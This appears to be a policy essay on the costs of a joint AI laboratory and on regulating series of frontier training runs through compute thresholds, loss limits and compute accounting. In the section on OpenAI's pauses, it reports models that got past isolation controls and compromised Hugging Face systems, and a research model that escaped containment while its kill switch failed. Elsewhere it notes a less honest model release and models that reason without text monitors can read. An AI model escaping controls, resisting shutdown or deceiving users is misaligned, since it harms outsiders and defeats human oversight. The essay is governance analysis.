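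Flyvbjerg and colleagues review four explanations of why IT is so risky: the technology is immature, the product is intangible, the goals are ambiguous, and the people affected resist it. A joint laboratory would face all four problems. Its goals would be especially ambiguous if some members wanted military independence, others wanted safety research, and others wanted help for local industry.

The second row, €36 billion, is a sensible starting point for a project that buys standard equipment. It is probably too low as a forecast for any of the actual proposals, because the overruns in the data are measured from the final investment decision, and none of the proposals has sites or signed contracts yet.

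The two-way split also leaves out running costs. Juijn and colleagues' detailed budget comes to €31.5 billion, of which €18 billion goes on chips and the links between them and €6.5 billion on buildings and cooling. The other €7 billion pays for staff, electricity and operations. (Their stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion for electricity instead of the €1.5 billion they list, but the difference is only 2% of the total.)

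### Design choices and their costs

Governments can't remove these risks, but they can arrange the project so that more of it repeats. The clearest case is for funding a series of training runs rather than just one. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier example, the 400,000 chips in the CERN for AI plan would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. A single campus would need 36 days. A government that funded only one model would soon have idle machines and a team that had just learned how to do the job. Most of the computing time should go to experiments, as it does at the companies with published figures. A series is politically harder to fund, because ministers have to commit money for years to models that nobody can describe yet.

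Starting with small models takes little extra computing power. Runs of 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP before one of 10²⁶ would add only 11% to the total. But it does take time, since each run has to finish before engineers can use its results in the next. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American national project could fund a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. But they add that scaling experiments and "derisking runs" take time, which may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Governments would also have to defend early models that are worse than the ones people already use, though this would be easier with Belfield's pilot, because nobody would expect it to outperform them.

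The evidence favours buying clusters of a kind that other customers already run and using the same hall design at each campus. This would send much of the money abroad and disappoint members who hoped to develop a chip industry. The CERN for AI plan includes programmes to design new, more efficient hardware. Those could be worthwhile as research, but if the main clusters depended on them, the project would have to invent its hardware, as ITER did, instead of buying it.

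If the large runs shared a single technical recipe, the project could apply lessons from each run to the next. Ten equal programmes would get only 20,000 superchips each, half a campus, and lessons from one might not apply to another. Juijn and colleagues warn against dividing computing power among training runs for different languages. But they also want several approaches, both because private companies mostly copy one another and because a flaw in a single recipe would affect every model. The Blueprint's mixture of many ideas at small scale and few at large scale seems the better compromise, though the project would have to refuse most members a large run for their favourite idea.

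Petropoulos and colleagues propose releasing money in stages. A programme's director would spend three months refining the plan and defending it before the institution's leaders and independent experts. Outside reviewers would then return at agreed checkpoints. For training runs, the reviewers could compare a model's loss and test scores with the forecast, and release money for a larger run only if they understood any gap.

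Staged funding has a serious drawback, because each checkpoint gives members a chance to leave. Leicht points out that the United States might encourage a member to leave by offering it data centres or easier access to chips. He wants members to hand over most of their resources at the start in a form they can't take back. Funding could still be staged if governments paid into a common fund at the beginning and technical reviewers decided when to release the money. Combining stages with an upfront commitment would be much harder if every parliament had to vote again after a disappointing model.

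### What a newcomer lacks

Even a well-designed new laboratory would lack the experience that its rivals built up over years of training runs. It would have no tested training program, no stock of reinforcement-learning environments, and no record of failed experiments to learn from. Published research and open models fill some of the gap. Leicht would get much of the rest by hiring people from the leading companies, which he describes as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects this to become less effective as the companies divide up their secrets more carefully among employees.

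Experienced staff are expensive to hire. Juijn and colleagues budget for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. Leicht also assumes about 3,000 staff but estimates their cost at $65 billion over four years, or about $5 million per person per year, including compensation for the shares that recruits would give up. At that rate, three years of pay would cost about $46 billion, more than the whole CERN for AI budget. Leicht's figures are admittedly guesses, but staff pay may be the least certain item in the budget, even though it looks small beside the chips.

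Leading companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments. A newcomer has to rent such models from its competitors until its own are good enough, and Leicht reports that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. He thinks the project could, if everything goes well, produce a basic model a few months behind the frontier within months of opening its first clusters, and a frontier model about two years after launch.

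This objection is much weaker against Belfield's partnership, which could include the American companies and their experience. Berg and Ho estimate that combining American computing resources alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. But a merger wouldn't automatically combine the companies' methods. Engineers would have to choose one company's recipe for each large run, and could lose some of what the others had learned.

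Long negotiations could be just as damaging as inexperience, because the cost of a leading cluster keeps rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that it will grow 1.9-fold a year, from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. On that trend, the cost would rise during ten months of talks by about as much as the mean overrun for IT projects, and during fifteen months by about as much as the mean overrun for nuclear power. They caution that the projection is unreliable. A project that followed the leaders might also need less computing power than the projection implies, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP.

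The CERN for AI plan shows how quickly a specification can become outdated. Juijn and colleagues planned 200,000 superchips, with 470 megawatts of IT power, to match the leading companies by 2026. By June 2026, the Colossus 2 campus alone had about twice that capacity. Europe has also been planning smaller AI "gigafactories". Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* reports that the European Commission allocated €20 billion to the first four or five. Abecassis and colleagues expected them to deliver chips by 2027, but The Good Lobby, a non-profit, says the flagship project is still roughly a year and a half away.

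If the partners buy chips before they agree on sites, the chips will lose value while they wait. Berg and Ho write off chips evenly over four years. At that rate, €13 billion of superchips would lose €3.25 billion during a year in a warehouse. A joint project should therefore settle its sites and power first, and then order the current generation of chips.

### Is second place worth paying for?

The proposals disagree most about what a partial success would be worth. Juijn and colleagues write that the owners could rent out the clusters if the models failed. Abecassis and colleagues write that the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because even a project that missed the frontier would leave behind trained people, data and infrastructure. Standard equipment makes this more credible because other customers can use it, whereas a half-built fusion reactor would be much harder to rent out.

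Leicht replies that a project that doesn't reach the frontier isn't worthwhile as a route to independence. He argues that if the United States restricts access to the best models, a slightly worse one won't protect anybody, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This is a strong argument about military and economic power, but he treats access as all or nothing. A country might have access most of the time and still want a secure model of its own for hospitals or government files. Leicht concedes that a model behind the frontier has such uses, though he thinks they don't justify a big joint project.

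He concludes of the full version that "in the real world, none of this will happen." He thinks a coalition could afford $500 billion but doubts that cautious governments would risk it on a technical bet. About $80 billion of it would go on keeping the support of voters and host regions, and the CERN for AI budget has no equivalent item.

People who mainly want to reduce the dangers of AI have a different reason to hesitate, because a new laboratory trying to catch up would add another developer without restraining the existing ones. They would rather governments agreed on limits and paid for a joint body to check whether companies comply. Alongside his partnership, Belfield proposes such a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would start by testing frontier models and later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

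In some ways, inspection suits a coalition better than frontier development does. An agency can start with a few sites, use much the same procedure at each, and improve it as inspectors learn. It doesn't need its own leading model or hundreds of thousands of chips. But it does need the cooperation of the countries where the leading companies work, above all the United States and China. Without those two countries, a coalition could more easily build its own laboratory than inspect theirs. An agency also wouldn't give its members a model to use if someone cut off their access to existing ones. Because the two kinds of project solve different problems, governments should decide which problem they have before comparing costs.

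## How should rules and oversight treat a series of training runs?

Governments that oversee AI companies, rather than compete with them, must decide when to intervene. For a dam or a reactor, the natural time is before construction starts, when the owner can still cancel at little cost. Regulators have many chances to intervene in a series of training runs, and they know more at each one than at the last. But the chances come quickly, and a slow decision may apply to a model that the company has already replaced.

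### Where a check can go

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra. An agency that spent three months reviewing the earlier model would have finished after the later one came out. Reviewers can save time by reusing parts of their last review. If a company trains its next model behind the same network barriers, reviewers only need to check any changes to them, but they still have to repeat the behaviour tests.

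| When the check happens | What reviewers know by then | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The plan, the forecast loss and the security arrangements | Anthropic's delay of its next run |
| Between pretraining and reinforcement learning | The base model's measured loss | OpenAI's proposed limits on loss |
| During reinforcement learning | How the model behaves on training tasks | OpenAI's pause in August 2026 |
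| Before staff use the model | The first full test results | A waiting period that Anthropic has suggested |
| Before release | All test results and the staff's experience | The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |

An early check can prevent more harm, but it rests on less evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several steps that Anthropic, the company he runs, has taken to slow down, including delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay. It makes sense to improve security before the weights exist, since nobody can take back a stolen copy. If the next run produces a new base model, as Nesov expects,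 the delay also comes at the point where surprises are most likely.

A check before release can come too late, because companies use their best models internally first. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with American and European rules, mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

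### What the law does now

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can apply the label to models below that threshold. Under the Act as adopted, developers have had to assess and reduce these models' risks since August 2025, and the Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

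California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

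None of these laws treats a training run as a project that needs approval before it starts. They may affect the whole series more than any single run, because a company can write one framework and apply it to each new model. OpenAI (2026) did this in May, with a single framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice.

California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A base model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would exceed the threshold after another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training. Without this provision, a company could stay below it by dividing one large project into several smaller runs.

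### What a compute threshold misses

The provision doesn't help with experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute. Suppose a company uses 10²⁷ FLOP on research in a year, with a tenth of it split equally between the final training runs of two models. Each model takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of California's threshold, even though the company has used ten times the threshold in total.

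Better training methods also let more capable models stay below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. backslashN notes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did so, even counting reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, if it put no limit on its internal research. If one of Anthropic's larger models did exceed the threshold, California's law would still require the company to publish a framework, but the duties tied to each new frontier model wouldn't cover the smaller models.

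Caputo (2025) foresaw part of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He warned that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that more pretraining is the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods such as longer reasoning. That warning has held up much better than the evidence he cited that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", which the training losses of 2026 have since contradicted.

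Missing a model could be more serious under an international agreement, because a country that wanted to cheat would try to stay below the threshold. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposed slowdown that would make new training methods public on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a developer using this year's methods could match it with a third as much compute. That would be 10²⁶ FLOP, so another improvement of the same size would put a model like Fable 5 well below the threshold.

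Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that lawmakers only need a first filter. Before there is a model to test, a developer can calculate a run's compute from the number of chips and days. The threshold also spares universities and small companies from rules meant for a few firms, and tests can then identify which models are dangerous.

This is a good reason to have a threshold, but also to set it low. Some extra paperwork for the developer of a harmless model above the threshold is less serious than missing a dangerous model below it, which may never be tested. Since June, Anthropic has argued that the United States should also use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. At the chip speed used earlier, 10,000 chips would reach that total in 29 days but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Lawmakers could also use a company's total research compute as a trigger, since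 dividing up the work can hide the compute of any one model more easily than the company's total.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies have already tried putting checks between stages of training. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
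| How long | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| Cause | A break-in at another company, and signs that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities | A research model's escape from a restricted environment |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger security and monitoring | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately relaxed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

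OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. The company isolated its training systems more thoroughly and decided separately when each type of work could resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers ran smaller ones to test the safeguards and collect evidence of alignment.

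OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems look for signs of trouble and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding any. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the model activity it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

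The new precautions didn't prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped its restricted environment on 20 September and that its shutdown mechanism failed. OpenAI had only begun introducing some of its new security requirements in August, so the escape doesn't prove that they were badly designed. But it shows that a company can pause, learn from an incident and resume before it has fixed the problem.

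The conditions for restarting were vague, too. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). It didn't name a test the safeguards had to pass or an outsider who had to agree. Such conditions leave the decision with a company that loses ground to its rivals each day it waits.

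On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was more specific, and argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

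In November, OpenAI divided its precautions into three stages (research, internal use and release), with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A job stops automatically if the monitoring system finds that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time it takes to notice the problem.

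### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pauses after an incident come too late to prevent it. Pachocki wants companies to agree in advance on points where they will stop. He had already written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

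Loss has some advantages over compute. In the earlier invented example, a limit just under 2.08 would stop a run at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If a better recipe tripled the model's efficiency, the same limit would stop it at about a third of that compute, whereas a compute threshold would let it continue. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also favors loss because it sums up a wide range of abilities, doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. He adds that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage he considers potentially risky.

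Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research, but has three objections to using it as a limit. The simplest is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and found that models with the same pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (with a 95% range of 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a fixed limit. The slowdown could be smaller in practice, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

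Kaplan also argues that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, a company close to the limit could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't buy low loss, but they would notice if the company made its finished model worse to score badly on a capability test. An auditor might catch some of this by completing the last part of pretraining on a copy of the model and measuring the loss again, but that wouldn't work if the company had trained the model with a different objective from the start.

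His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because it magnifies mistakes in the rewards. His evidence includes the audit in which Claude models with stronger bases behaved better. But those models went through post-training together, so their scores don't show what happens when a company uses extra reinforcement learning to make up for a weak base. Lorica adds that companies held back by a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

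Stronger base models bring their own dangers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. He replies that the monitoring models can improve too, and concludes that limiting pretraining alone would be riskier. That is plausible, but neither company has published the experiment that would settle it.

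A common limit on loss would also require companies to measure loss on the same text. Outsiders can currently compare only how fast two companies' losses fall, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) points out. Even with a shared text, nobody would know where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

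### Several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its general capability and ability to evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Independent evaluators inside the company, with much the same access as employees, would test models before release. Kaplan also mentions Amodei's suggestion that companies wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research.

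Using several measures makes it harder to manipulate the result, but the companies have to agree on how to combine them. Suppose there are three independent tests, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If a company has to stop when any test raises an alarm, the tests will catch 99% of dangerous models but also stop 27% of safe ones. If it has to stop only when all three do, there will be hardly any false alarms, but about half of the dangerous models will get through. Real tests would make some of the same mistakes, so combining them would help less. Still, a rule that lets any one test stop a run seems better when a missed danger does much more harm than a delay.

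The two companies may not be far apart. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a later OpenAI proposal for a series of thresholds, with loss as one of several tests. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass.

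### Accounting for all the compute

Loss limits and compute thresholds apply to particular models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead that companies account for all of their compute, including the compute used for experiments that other rules miss.

Each company would log every job on its chips, along with the chip-hours used, the person responsible, and the code, data or model involved. It would convert chip-hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made AI safer. The company would then publish the totals, its methods and an estimate of its errors, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

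Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might report:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A regulator could use these accounts to check whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing less capabilities research or had just moved the work from one large run to many small ones. The accounts wouldn't show whether any particular model was dangerous, so the regulator would still need to test the models.

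The classification is the weakest part of the scheme. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and a company would have a reason to label borderline work as something else. As a safeguard, each report would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of that compute were mislabelled, one report would have a 79% chance of including a mislabelled project. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26% for one report but 84% over six reports, which would take about three months. Repetition therefore helps inspectors as well as builders, as long as the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise the mislabelled projects.

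Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these reports in the safety frameworks that California requires. Companies would later move the reports to financial disclosures or another form that carries real liability, giving executives a strong reason to check the figures.

### Cost risk and safety risk

The evidence on megaprojects is mostly about cost, so it can mislead a regulator whose main concern is harm. When a project goes over budget, the owner and its funders bear most of the cost, and they can limit it by abandoning the work, as the owners of V. C. Summer did. Harm from an AI model can fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which didn't commission OpenAI's tests and couldn't have called them off.

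Some megaprojects endanger outsiders too, since a dam can burst and an accident at a nuclear plant can force people from their homes. But finishing a reactor on budget doesn't show that it is safe, and regulators shouldn't infer a model's safety from a smooth training run either. Even an accurate forecast of loss doesn't show how the finished model will behave. A large error in the forecast is more informative to a safety reviewer, because it means the developers have made something they didn't expect.

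Learning through repetition also works only if everyone survives the failures and can recover from them. Planet Labs lost 26 satellites and built more. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that thieves have copied. It also couldn't undo the release of an engineered disease that a model had helped someone make.

The chance of at least one irreversible failure in a series of n runs is

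1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance in each run, assuming that the runs are independent. If p is 1%, the chance over 20 runs is 18%. Suppose instead that developers learn as quickly as Wright's aircraft makers, so that the risk of a run falls by 20% with each doubling of the number of runs. The chance over 20 runs would then be about 10%. These are invented numbers, and the real risk could rise over time if models became dangerous faster than developers learned to control them. But even quick learning leaves much of the risk in place, because the early runs happen before there has been much to learn from.

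### Are small steps safer?

Many people still think that frequent small steps are safer than rare large ones. A company that releases modest improvements can find a problem in a model only slightly better than the last, while one that saves up improvements for years may face several new problems at once. Small steps also give users and security teams time to adapt. OpenAI takes a similar view of regulation in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for governments to agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn from experience.

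Whether small steps reduce the total risk depends on how risk grows with the size of a step. If a step ten times as large is ten times as risky, dividing it into ten leaves the total risk unchanged. If it is a hundred times as risky, because surprises interact, ten small steps carry a tenth of the risk. Small steps also help if a slightly weaker model shows some signs of a dangerous ability. They help less if the ability appears suddenly, or if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

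OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. The Hugging Face incident was serious but limited, and it led the company to improve its security before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Yet GPT-6.1 Astra, a minor update by its version number, was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers can't exempt minor updates, because a small change in capability can evidently come with a larger change in behaviour.

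Small steps also don't guarantee a slow pace, since ten in a year may take a company as far as one big step would. They protect people only if somebody examines each model and has the power to stop the next. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. By that definition, whether a company releases a model every month or every two years doesn't determine whether it is pacing itself.

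People who want a slower pace disagree widely about how much time the checks need. Amodei calls for speed limits in law but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would probably require an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to give governments time to negotiate one. Regulators can fit their checks into the gaps between runs if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, those gaps are far too short and governments would have to lengthen them together before better checks could make much difference.
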